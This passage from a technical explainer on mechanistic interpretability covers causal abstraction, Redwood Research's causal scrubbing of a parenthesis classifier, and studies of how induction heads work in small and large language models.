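Neither test directly checks the intermediate values. Jenner and colleagues point out that an algorithm can contain invented steps and still pass both tests, as long as those steps don't affect the output. They therefore argue that 100% accuracy doesn't always make an algorithm a valid causal abstraction. Wu and colleagues say that 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. The disagreement is partly about scope, because the formal result behind Wu and colleagues' claim concerns algorithms reduced to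 a single intermediate variable. If an algorithm has several, a perfect score does not establish that the steps between them are correct.

### Can a flexible alignment fit anything?

DAS uses only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. A network might, for example, represent a variable along a curve, which a rotation would miss. One could instead learn a more flexible translation, as long as it can be reversed after the swap.

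Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily flexible. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output. The network must also have enough neurons to match the steps of the algorithm.

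This is roughly because the activations at a layer then identify the input completely. After a swap, the step that translates back has information about both the base and the source. If that step is flexible enough, it can compute the algorithm's answer itself and pass the rest of the network an activation that produces this answer, which gives perfect accuracy.

The researchers also showed that this can happen in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. Their algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They trained a small reversible neural network as the translation. It reached 100% accuracy even on models with random parameters, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but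 an eight-layer translation fitted that model almost perfectly from the start of training.

The simplest reply is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. The theorem doesn't apply to these, and in the same experiment they became more accurate roughly as the model got better at the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents such a variable non-linearly. But researchers have found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, and *Causal Abstraction* warns against building linearity into the theory. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that linear translations sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests they too can learn part of it.

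Another reply is that a real alignment should work on inputs unlike the ones used to find it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested their translations on different sets of names, accuracy was low. Wu and colleagues had a similar result in 2023 with a randomly initialised model of Alpaca's size, on which Boundless DAS reached at most 69% accuracy, about the same as always giving the most common answer. Its accuracy fell to 0% in the new settings where the alignments in Alpaca still worked.

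This makes the Alpaca result much more convincing than an accuracy of 0.86 or 0.90 alone would be. It also means that a score from a more flexible method is hard to interpret without a score for a random network and a test on unfamiliar inputs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods substantially improved results at finding causal variables in a competition based on MIB. Those gains could come from representations that rotations miss, or from translations that do some of the computation themselves.

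## How much of a parenthesis-balancing classifier does its hand-written algorithm explain?

Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a very small model that classifies whether parentheses are balanced, a task a short program can solve. The researchers had already analysed the model by hand and written down how they thought it worked. Their best broad explanation recovered 93% of the loss, and the full set of detailed claims recovered 72%.

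### The task and the algorithm

The classifier is a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. It reads up to 40 parentheses between a start marker and an end marker, and gives its answer at the start marker, position 0. Each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Most of the training data was random strings of even length, but Redwood also included some special cases and some strings that other models had misclassified.

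The experiments use only random strings, 26% of which are balanced. On these, the model has a loss of 0.0003 and is right 99.99% of the time. It is less accurate on tricky strings, which the explanation isn't meant to cover.

The hypothesised algorithm scans the string from right to left and keeps track of the nesting depth, adding 1 for each closing parenthesis and subtracting 1 for each open one. It then applies two tests:

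- *Equal count*: the depth is back to 0 at the leftmost parenthesis.
- *Horizon*: the depth never falls below 0.

A string is balanced if it passes both. Here are two short examples, with the positions in the order of the scan:

| Position | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First string, "(())"** | ) | ) | ( | ( |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Proportion open | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| **Second string, "())("** | ( | ) | ) | ( |
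| Depth | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Proportion open | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The first string passes both tests. The second has two opening and two closing parentheses, so it passes the equal-count test, but it fails the horizon test at position 4, where nothing closes the final opening parenthesis.

The rows marked "proportion open" show what Redwood thinks the model computes instead of the depth. At each position, this is the share of parentheses from there to the end of the string that are open. A depth of 0 corresponds to a proportion of 0.5, and a negative depth to a proportion above 0.5, so the model can run both tests on proportions.

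Redwood also found that the model separately checks whether the string starts with an open parenthesis. This check is logically redundant, because any string that starts with a closing parenthesis fails at least one of the other tests. But the same part of the model handles this check and the equal-count test, so the researchers combined them. The combined test, called the *extended count test* below, passes when the counts are equal and the first parenthesis is open.

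### Which component does what

Redwood labels each attention head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the last layer. The hypothesis assigns the steps like this:

1. Head 0.0 computes the proportion of open parentheses at every position.
2. The MLPs in the first two layers turn the proportions into yes-or-no results. At position 1 they compute the extended count test, and at every position they compute the horizon test for that position.
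3. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result of the extended count test from position 1 to position 0.
4. Head 2.1 looks for a horizon failure at any position and writes the result to position 0.

The account of head 0.0 is the most precise. At an open parenthesis, the head spreads its attention roughly evenly over that position and all later ones, whichever parentheses they contain. It copies a vector h_open from each open parenthesis and a vector h_close from each closing one. If a proportion p of the parentheses are open, the head's output is therefore about p·h_open + (1 − p)·h_close. This can be rearranged as

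(h_open + h_close)/2 + (2p − 1)(h_open − h_close)/2

The first term is the same for every string. The second, which Redwood calls φ(p), changes with the proportion p. It is zero when p is 0.5 and points in opposite directions above and below that value. Because h_open and h_close point in almost exactly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is −0.995), φ(p) alone approximates the output well.

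Before scrubbing, the researchers estimated how far heads 2.0 and 2.1 each push the answer towards "balanced" or "unbalanced". As expected, both heads favoured "balanced" on balanced strings, and on strings that failed only the extended count test, head 2.0 favoured "unbalanced" and head 2.1 "balanced". But on strings that failed only the horizon test, head 2.0 favoured "unbalanced" about half the time, although these strings pass the extended count test, whose result it is supposed to indicate. Head 2.1 also missed some strings that failed both tests. The researchers therefore already knew that the hypothesis was incomplete, and could use scrubbing to measure how much this mattered.

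### From 88% to 93% with a better test

Redwood ran each experiment on 2,000 scrubbed inputs. The standard errors of the losses are between 0.03 and 0.07, except for the baseline's, which is 0.12.

| Experiment | Claim | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Baseline | Labels shuffled | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 report equal count, head 2.1 reports the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
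| 1b | 1a with the extended count test | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 2a | 1b, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the count from head 0.0 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| 2b | 2a, and head 0.0 encodes the proportion as φ(p) | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 3a | 1b, and head 2.1 reads a separate horizon result at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | 3a with an adjusted proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

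The percentages are as Redwood published them, though a loss of 0.55 works out at 87%.

Experiment 1a tests only a broad claim about the three heads that write the test results to position 0. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 each run on another string with the same equal-count result as the reference string, and head 2.1 runs on one with the same horizon result. All other direct inputs to the final step come from a random string.

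This recovered 88% of the loss. However, the scrubbed model's average loss was 0.25 on unbalanced strings and 1.31 on balanced ones, so it was too biased towards answering "unbalanced".

The missing check on the first parenthesis explains much of this. If the reference string is "(())", experiment 1a may run head 2.0 on ")(()" instead, because that string also has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. But head 2.0 responds to the closing parenthesis at the start and pushes the answer towards "unbalanced". Experiment 1b uses the extended count test, which rules out this swap. The loss on balanced strings halved to 0.65, and the score rose to 93%.

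The change also permits some new swaps. If the reference string fails the count test, heads 1.0 and 2.0 may now run on strings like ")(()", which the new hypothesis also treats as failures. If the heads had responded more weakly to these strings than to other failures, the loss on unbalanced strings would have risen, but it fell from 0.25 to 0.18.

The researchers pointed out that the 88% alone did not show that 1a used the wrong test. The two count tests give the same result on most strings, so most of the swaps were harmless. Redwood could see the improvement only because it had a better candidate to compare with 1a. One way to look for such errors is to run the same experiment with and without scrubbing one component and examine the swaps that did the most damage.

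### What heads 1.0 and 2.0 read

Experiment 1b specifies what heads 1.0 and 2.0 compute but not how they compute it. The claim in 2a is that they depend only on head 0.0's output at position 1 and whether the first parenthesis is open.

The algorithm can now scramble much more of the model. It first picks a string for head 2.0 that matches the reference on the extended count test. It then picks another string, matched on the same test, for the copy of head 0.0 that feeds head 2.0. It picks a third string for the first parenthesis, matched only on whether that parenthesis is open, so this string may have unequal numbers of open and close parentheses. Head 1.0 gets its own set of strings, and all the other inputs are random. A single run combines ten strings, five of which are random.

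The score fell from 93% to 88%. Redwood considered this reasonable evidence for the hypothesis, since making the claim much more specific had lowered the score by only five points. But Redwood also ran a control in which the copies of head 0.0 on these routes received random strings, and the control still recovered 84%.

The control makes the support for 2a quite weak. Even when head 0.0's output is random, head 2.1 still runs on a string with the right horizon result, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 still receive the right information about the first parenthesis. That is enough to score 84%, and adding the claim that head 0.0 supplies the count raises the score only to 88%. Experiment 1b leaves everything that heads 1.0 and 2.0 read intact and gets 93%, so 2a closes less than half of the gap between the control and 1b. Redwood called the difference between 84% and 88% significant, which suggests that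 head 0.0 does contribute, but most of what heads 1.0 and 2.0 use must reach them in some other form or by some other route.

Experiment 2b tests the formula for head 0.0. The researchers split the head's output into φ(p) and an error, kept φ(p), and swapped the errors freely between strings. The loss was 0.53, practically the same as in 2a, so the errors don't seem to matter. This supports the claim about how the head encodes the proportion, but not the claim about which proportion it computes on each string, since a mistake there would already have worsened the result of 2a. The control also limits this result, because the score would probably have fallen only to about 84% even if φ(p) had carried no useful information.

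Such controls are important because a model can encode a variable without relying on it much. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on a related task, predicting which of 20 to 40 kinds of bracket should close next. They could estimate the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 on their harder tasks, but deleting the directions that encoded it did not reduce accuracy. Preventing the second layer from attending to the matching open bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random position cut it by about one point.

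Depth matters less for that task than for Redwood's, because the right answer depends on which kind of bracket opened last. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the attention head uses depth to determine where it attends. Their result still shows why finding the proportion of open parentheses in head 0.0's output isn't enough.

### One bad position out of forty

The other half of the hypothesis is that each position has its own horizon result by the time head 2.1 reads it, and that the head checks them all. Experiment 3a therefore takes the head's input at each position from a different string. The string for position 7, for example, must be at least seven parentheses long and have the same horizon result at position 7 as the string it replaces, but can otherwise be anything.

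The score dropped to 77%. The average loss on balanced strings was 3.61, the same as giving the right answer a probability of 2.7%. Balanced strings make up 26% of the data but account for about 0.94 of the total loss of 0.97.

This happened because head 2.1 responds to a failure at any position. In an ordinary run on a balanced string, no position contains a sign of failure. In the scrubbed model, up to 40 positions come from 40 separate strings, and some of these contain such a sign even though they pass Redwood's horizon test at that position. Suppose 3% of the substitutes do (an invented figure). The chance that all 40 are clean is then 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%, so head 2.1 would receive at least one sign of failure on about 70% of balanced strings. The scrubbed model can therefore misclassify most balanced strings even when the definition is right 97% of the time at each position.

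Part of the problem was the assumption that head 0.0 attends only to the current position and later ones. In fact, it also gives a little attention to earlier positions. Redwood therefore defined an adjusted proportion:

p_adj = b × (proportion open before the position) + (1 − b) × (proportion open from the position onwards)

Here b is the share of attention that goes to earlier positions. The researchers estimated it from the attention pattern for each position and string length.

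In the string "((()", the part from position 3 onward is "()", so the ordinary proportion is 0.5 and the horizon test passes. But both earlier parentheses are open, so if b is 0.2 at position 3, the adjusted proportion is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which fails. In 3a, the algorithm could put this activation into a balanced string because it had passed the ordinary test. In 3b, it matches strings on the adjusted test instead, so it no longer makes this swap. The loss fell to 0.68 and the score rose to 84%, with the improvement coming from balanced strings.

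The adjusted algorithm still classifies every string correctly. At position 1 there is nothing earlier to attend to, so the count test doesn't change. If a string passes that test, half of its parentheses are open, so the parts before and after any later position can't both be more than half open. Head 0.0 always gives the later part more weight than its length alone would give it, so the adjusted proportion exceeds 0.5 exactly when the ordinary one does. If a string fails the count test, it is unbalanced regardless of the horizon test's result.

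The adjustment also explains some of head 2.1's apparent mistakes. A string that ends in an open parenthesis always fails the ordinary horizon test, yet head 2.1 often doesn't respond when the string has many more closing parentheses than open ones. At the last position, head 0.0 spreads much of its attention over the earlier closing parentheses, so the adjusted proportion stays low. Head 2.0 can still detect that these strings are unbalanced because their counts of open and closing parentheses differ.

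Redwood made one more correction to head 2.1's inputs. The researchers swapped one position at a time, looked for patterns in the strings that caused high losses, and found that the closing marker carries information about the last parenthesis. They then allowed swaps between closing markers only if the last parentheses matched, which lowered the loss by about two standard errors.

### All the claims together

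Experiment 4 combines experiment 2b's account of heads 1.0 and 2.0 with experiment 3b's account of head 2.1. The resulting loss was 1.22. This counts as 72% of the loss recovered, but it is worse than the loss from a constant guess. Accuracy was 82%.

Testing the details about heads 1.0 and 2.0 together with those about head 2.1 raised the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. Separately, they raised it from 0.30 in experiment 1b to 0.53 and 0.68, increases of 0.23 and 0.38. Adding both increases to 0.30 gives 0.91, which is less than the combined loss. This is perhaps because when only one half of the model gets misleading inputs, the other half can partly make up for it. Redwood noted that the losses roughly add up, since 0.53 + 0.68 = 1.21, but that sum counts the 0.30 twice.

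The researchers had early evidence that head 1.1, which the hypothesis leaves out, detects some horizon failures and copies this information to position 1, where head 2.0 reads it. That would explain why head 2.0 favoured "unbalanced" on so many strings that failed only the horizon test. Experiments 2a and 2b treat this route as unimportant and scramble it, which probably accounts for some of the drop from 93% to 88%.

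Other parts of the explanation were vague. Redwood claimed that the MLPs turn proportions into test results, but didn't specify which neurons do this or how. Redwood also tried two more specific versions of the claim about head 2.1's inputs, 3c and 3d. Both scored better than 3a, but for reasons the researchers thought were unjustified.

Redwood also chose a readable description of head 0.0 over a more accurate one. The researchers could have estimated its attention at each position separately, which they suggested might help predict which strings would fool the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* includes a prediction of this kind for a similar mechanism. In a small model trained on Python code, one attention head averages a signal for open square brackets over all the preceding text, and another responds only if the average is high enough. The model uses this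 to choose whether to close a list with one bracket or two.

The researchers predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close it with one bracket instead of two. They also predicted that unmatched open brackets in a comment before a simple list would make the model close the list with two brackets instead of one. Both tricks worked, and the first also worked on ordinary models of similar ability. Redwood's classifier might have a related weakness, because when a string has two more open parentheses than closed ones, the proportion of open parentheses is 0.75 in a string of four but only 0.525 in a string of 40.

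### Do similar classifiers learn the same algorithm?

Redwood studied one trained network. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses. They left out of the training data every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but incorrect nesting, such as "())(". A model could therefore classify the training data correctly by checking the nesting or just by comparing the counts, and the researchers used the omitted strings to find out which it had learned.

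All the models scored at least 99% on ordinary strings, but they differed widely from one another on the missing strings. Sixty-six accepted all of them, as a model would if it only compared the numbers of open and close parentheses. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of them, which is close to what a model that checked for proper nesting would do. Another 18, all with a single layer, classified them by whether the first parenthesis was open. The three checks in Redwood's algorithm thus appeared as separate rules in different networks.

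Redwood's percentages also barely reflect how well the explanation covers these missing strings. Redwood's data did include a few strings that pass the extended count test and fail the horizon test, but so few that the explanation could describe the model's handling of them badly with little effect on the average loss.

Li and colleagues then looked for attention heads that, like head 2.1, distinguish the positions where a string breaks the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a head that did this on ordinary strings also rejected most of the missing strings. But these heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers forced all the heads in a model to spread their attention evenly, models whose heads consistently attended to violations became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, but models with a more common type of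 head, which attends to violations only if the last parenthesis is itself a violation, became better at it.

The same intervention reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated. The researchers suspect that backup mechanisms make up for the damage on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. A head that seems to perform the horizon test may therefore do something else, and an experiment on ordinary strings may not reveal this.

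Small changes in the training data can also determine which algorithm a network learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) retrained 100 models on the same task with each of three datasets. With the original data, the models rejected 31% of the badly nested test strings on average. Wang and Murfet then added strings that were balanced except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. The counting rule and the nesting rule both reject these strings, so the additions did not directly favor either one. Yet all 100 models trained with them learned to compare counts, and they rejected 0.4% of the badly nested test strings.

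Adding strings with nearly equal counts had the opposite effect and raised the average to 50%. Wang and Murfet had chosen both sets by estimating how each training string affects the complexity of the two solutions, on the theory that training favours the simpler one. The second set worked by making the nesting solution simpler, although they had expected it to make the counting solution more complex.

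## How much of induction does the two-head explanation account for?

Redwood Research also used causal scrubbing to test the standard explanation of induction in a small language model, which, unlike the parenthesis classifier, uses the same components for many tasks. The explanation, which involves two attention heads, recovered 35% of the loss. Redwood's revised versions recovered up to 91%, partly by adding detail and partly by claiming less.

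### The standard account

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, in a transformer with two layers and no MLPs. Suppose token B follows token A early in a passage, and A then appears again. To predict B, the model has to get from the second A back to the earlier B, but B's own token vector contains no information about what came before it. Two heads in different layers get round this:

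1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. The residual stream at B now records that A came just before.
2. In the second layer, an *induction head* compares a query made from the second A with the keys at earlier positions. The key at B contains a trace of A, so the two match. The head attends to B and copies it, which raises B's logit.

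In symbols, let x_i be the token vector at the second A and x_j the one at B. If the previous-token head attends only to the preceding position, it adds M·x_{j−1} to the stream at B, where M is the product of its output and value matrices. The attention score from the second A to B then contains the term

(W_Q · x_i) · (W_K · M · x_{j−1})

where W_Q and W_K are the induction head's query and key matrices. In a trained model this term is large when x_i and x_{j−1} are the same token. B's own vector x_j doesn't appear in it, and matters only for what the head copies.

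Elhage and colleagues showed that the model's matrices favour matching and copying in this way, and that the heads worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens. They called this mechanism the minimal way to build an induction head and noted that other versions could be more complicated. After fixing a bug in their software, they reported that two of the induction heads in their model also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

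Barez and colleagues describe the two heads as sufficient to implement induction in the two-layer model. That can be true even if the trained heads also rely heavily on other things, and Redwood measured how much they do.

### Redwood's test

Redwood's model also had two layers and no MLPs, with eight heads in each layer. The researchers ran it on 300-token passages of web text. They used the attention patterns to identify heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as the previous-token head.

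Induction is useful after some tokens and not others, so Redwood scored the model only on predictions after certain tokens. To choose them, the researchers compared two simple ways to predict what follows a token A. The first uses only how often each token follows A in general. The second adjusts this for the current passage:

log-odds of B = general log-odds of B after A + β(m − n)

Here m is the number of times B has followed A earlier in the passage, n is the number of times something else has, and β is a constant. Suppose "ley" follows "urs" 10% of the time in general and has followed it both times so far in this passage. If β is 1, the adjustment raises the probability of "ley" from 10% to 45%. Redwood kept the tokens for which the second method had a clearly lower average loss, but didn't check whether induction gave the right answer in each case.

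On these predictions, the intact model had a loss of 0.160. When Redwood replaced the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on another passage, the loss rose to 0.213. For a single prediction, those losses mean giving the correct token probabilities of 85% and 81%. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 gap, so 0% corresponds to the loss with both heads' outputs replaced, whereas in the parenthesis experiments it corresponded to the loss with shuffled labels.

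The standard account makes a claim about each of the induction heads' three inputs, and Redwood tested them separately:

- *Values* come straight from the token vectors, without any help from first-layer heads. Scrambling what the first-layer heads contribute to the values left 90% of the loss recovered.
- *Keys* depend only on what head 0.0 copies from the previous token. This recovered 79%. Redwood took head 0.0's attention weights from another passage, so the test also covered the claim that the head attends to the previous token whatever the text.
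- *Queries* come straight from the token vectors. This recovered only 51%.

Imposing all three claims at once gave a score of 35%. The loss was 0.213 − 0.35 × 0.053 ≈ 0.194, so roughly two thirds of the benefit of the induction heads disappeared.

The two-head account explains what the heads copy much better than how they find it. The three separate tests lost 10, 21 and 49 points, a total of 80, but the combined test lost only 65. The losses therefore overlap, whereas in the parenthesis classifier they compounded. They probably overlap because a head that already attends to the wrong place loses little more when its values are also slightly wrong.

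Redwood's researchers weren't very surprised by the result. They asked some of the people who wrote the 2022 induction heads paper to guess it before hearing it, and the guesses were roughly right. People who knew the circuit well apparently didn't expect the short account to reproduce most of what the heads do.

### From 35% to 91%, and back to 89%

Redwood then revised the hypothesis five times. The losses in the last column follow from the percentages.

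| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.194 |
| 1. Add the average attention of first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.180 |
| 2. Use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.173 |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 |
| 4. Treat three of them as attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 |
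| 5. Separate typical from atypical tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 0.166 |

The first revision recognises that many first-layer heads attend partly to the current position, where they add a predictable transformation of the token's own vector. The induction heads can learn to read this transformed version as well as the original. Redwood let all the first-layer heads contribute, but took their attention patterns from another passage. The score rose to 62%, and the values were almost fully explained at 97%. Much of what the standard account had missed was therefore quite simple, and depended little on how these heads respond to a particular text.

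The second revision lets the queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it. When "Durs" appears for the second time, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier occurrence, which is better evidence that "ley" comes next than a match on "urs" alone. This revision raised the score to 76%. Redwood tried other sets of positions and found that the last three were the smallest set that captured nearly all of the improvement. The induction heads seem to match short phrases as well as single tokens, though the extra tokens might also help determine which Bs the heads copy.

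The third revision concerns heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which often attend to every copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, head 0.2 attends to every earlier "Democratic". In the first layer, each copy provides the same vector, so the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current position. But when Redwood used the attention pattern from another passage, where the matching tokens are in different places, the head attended to unrelated words and its output became noise.

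Redwood therefore stopped scrubbing these three heads and the previous-token head where they feed the queries and keys. The score rose to 91%, but only because the hypothesis now specified less. The test no longer checked what half of the first layer's heads passed to the queries and keys. The researchers were happy with the score but not with how unspecific the hypothesis had become.

The fourth revision again makes a definite claim about heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Redwood split each head's output into what it would be if the head attended only to the current token, plus an error, and scrambled the error. The queries still recovered 97%, one point less than with the heads left alone, so this description of the three heads is nearly complete for the queries. The overall score fell to 86%, mainly because this revision restored the stricter version of the keys from the second revision.

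The fifth revision improves the keys by describing when head 0.0 does not attend to the previous token. For example, the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe in "I've" into two tokens, and the head attends from "ve" to "I", skipping both. When the previous token is "a" or "an", the head tends to look two tokens back. When the current token is a full stop or "to", the head attends to it more than usual. Redwood labelled all such positions atypical and swapped attention patterns only between positions with the same label. This raised the score to 89%, even though the rule crudely treats a full stop and a word after "an" as interchangeable. Similar lists of exceptions appear again in what circuit explanations leave out.

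The 89% figure therefore comes from a much longer explanation than the one Redwood started with. It still involves matching and copying, but it includes every head in the first layer, phrases of up to three tokens and special rules for punctuation.

Redwood staff later tested similar claims on a model of the same design in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023). The standard account explained only 28%. This score covers every token in the text, not just those where induction helps, and counts any change in a token's loss as an error, even an improvement. When the researchers also let the first-layer heads pass on information about the relevant token, the score for values rose from 64% to 86% and the score for queries from 49% to 73%. The score for keys rose only from about 53% to 56%. The researchers took this as a sign that tokens before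 the previous one matter too, which agrees with Redwood's second revision.

Induction can involve more than two heads. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to label images from two labelled examples. It developed several induction heads and three previous-token heads, and each previous-token head could support more than one induction head. The model reached 98% accuracy with all second-layer heads except the strongest induction head switched off, and it did about as well with only that head switched off. Removing any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference.

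### Two definitions of an induction head

The results so far concern small models, in which researchers can trace the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues wanted to study models of up to 13 billion parameters, in which they couldn't trace it, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (*prefix matching*) and raise that token's logit (*copying*). This definition doesn't require a previous-token head or any other particular mechanism.

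Variengien (2023), in *Some common confusion about induction heads*, warned that people often confuse the two definitions of an induction head. They explain the two-head mechanism from the small model, then say that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. But the evidence for the second claim concerns heads that researchers selected by their behaviour, and doesn't show that those heads use the two-head mechanism.

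One reason is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of an alternative that uses positions. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. The crucial information reaches the induction head through its queries instead of its keys. Redwood's model can't do this, because its design keeps information about position out of the residual stream.

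Another reason is that random tokens remove nearly everything else a head could respond to. Variengien suspects that some heads do complicated things with ordinary text and fall back on induction only when nothing else works. The 13-billion-parameter model contains examples of heads whose scores give little hint of what they do:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies text literally | 0.89 | 0.75 |
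| Finds the matching word in another language | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Matches abstract patterns | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Olsson and colleagues tested the third head on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the same type, even when the words were different. Yet the third head scored higher on literal prefix matching than the head that copies text literally.

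The behavioural test can also miss heads. Variengien mentions an experiment on GPT-2 small that replaced the distant part of a head's context with unrelated text. Some heads depended heavily on that context but had low induction scores, and their function was unclear.

Findings about the mechanism in a small model are equally weak evidence about large models. Variengien thinks the two-head circuit is probably the best short description of the heads in the two-layer model, but doesn't know whether it is mostly right with some details missing or covers only a small part of what they do. If the description is incomplete even there, a high score on random tokens can't show that it explains a head deep in a model with billions of parameters.

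Researchers still mostly use the behavioural definition. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, for instance, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) score heads by their attention patterns on 1,000 repeated random sequences. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the evidence for induction heads in large models as mainly behavioural.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used a model's weights to group heads that are well placed to pass information to each other. One group contained all five of the model's known induction heads, and removing that group reduced the model's ability to copy from context by 94.7%. This shows that copying depends on the group, but not that its members follow the two-head algorithm. Redwood's 35% instead measures how much of the benefit survives if the heads receive only the information that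 the algorithm uses.

### Choosing among earlier matches

Recent work on larger models gives no percentage comparable to Redwood's, but it shows where the standard account falls short. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded what all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended to in passages from four novels. Heads often attend to the start of the text or another uninformative token when they have nothing to copy. Excluding that attention, only 1.7% went to the token that followed the current token's most recent earlier occurrence. This figure doesn't measure how much induction contributes to the model's predictions.

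Longer matches attracted more attention, as in Redwood's model. A token that followed a one-token match received 1.7 times as much attention as an average token at the same distance. The ratio was 3.8 after a two-token match and 4.6 after a match of three or more tokens.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can do this kind of graded matching. If the attention scores are extreme, the circuit counts only what followed exact matches of a fixed length. With more moderate scores, partial matches also count, but less, so the basic circuit can produce some fuzziness.

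Ordinary text often contains several earlier matches for A with different continuations, and the rule "find A and copy what followed" doesn't determine which continuation to copy. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a line of Shakespeare repeated seven times. One induction head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. When the researchers scrambled the words of the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it.

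*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tested induction heads on text that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco and ends with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". The Alamo is in San Antonio. An induction head in an early layer attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", but one in a later layer attended more to "Antonio".

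The researchers also looked for the source of the extra context, using artificial sequences in which the right continuation depends on several earlier tokens. They switched off a head, located just before one of the induction heads, that always attends to the previous token. The induction head still attended mainly to tokens that followed earlier matches, which it should not be able to do on the standard account, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the ones from the right context. Apparently, the supposed previous-token head was passing on information about a longer stretch of text, and the induction head could get the previous token from somewhere else.

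In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) show how such a selection could work in principle. They constructed a three-layer circuit that identifies from the text which earlier tokens the next one depends on, and proved that its selection approaches the statistically best one as the text gets longer.

Which earlier occurrence the model copies from may also depend on meaning. Oskin selected 16 heads in Mistral-7B that seemed to copy from earlier occurrences of the current token, and used them to predict the model's top guess. A simple predictor improved by about 1.6 percentage points when it copied from the occurrence these heads attended to. It improved by 0.6 to 0.7 points when it copied from the latest occurrence, and by just under 1 point with the best rule based only on the text.

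When the heads were right and the longest-match rule was wrong, the heads had usually attended to an occurrence that shared no preceding token with the current text. After "said the", for example, they attended to "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. Oskin didn't ablate any heads, so the evidence is again behavioural.

### Matching sounds and copying meanings

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined what induction heads match in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Heads in early layers often copied text literally, while those in middle layers matched on more abstract features. One head matched rhymes. At "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hadn't appeared before. To find out why, the researchers split the attention score into contributions from pairs of learned features. The largest contribution came from pairing a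 feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound.

After the head found the line break, it copied it exactly as an ordinary induction head would. Only its attention pattern was fuzzy. This fits Redwood's results, in which the standard account explained the values well and the queries badly. Other heads in Haiku matched words across languages, antonyms, or family relations such as "aunt" and "uncle".

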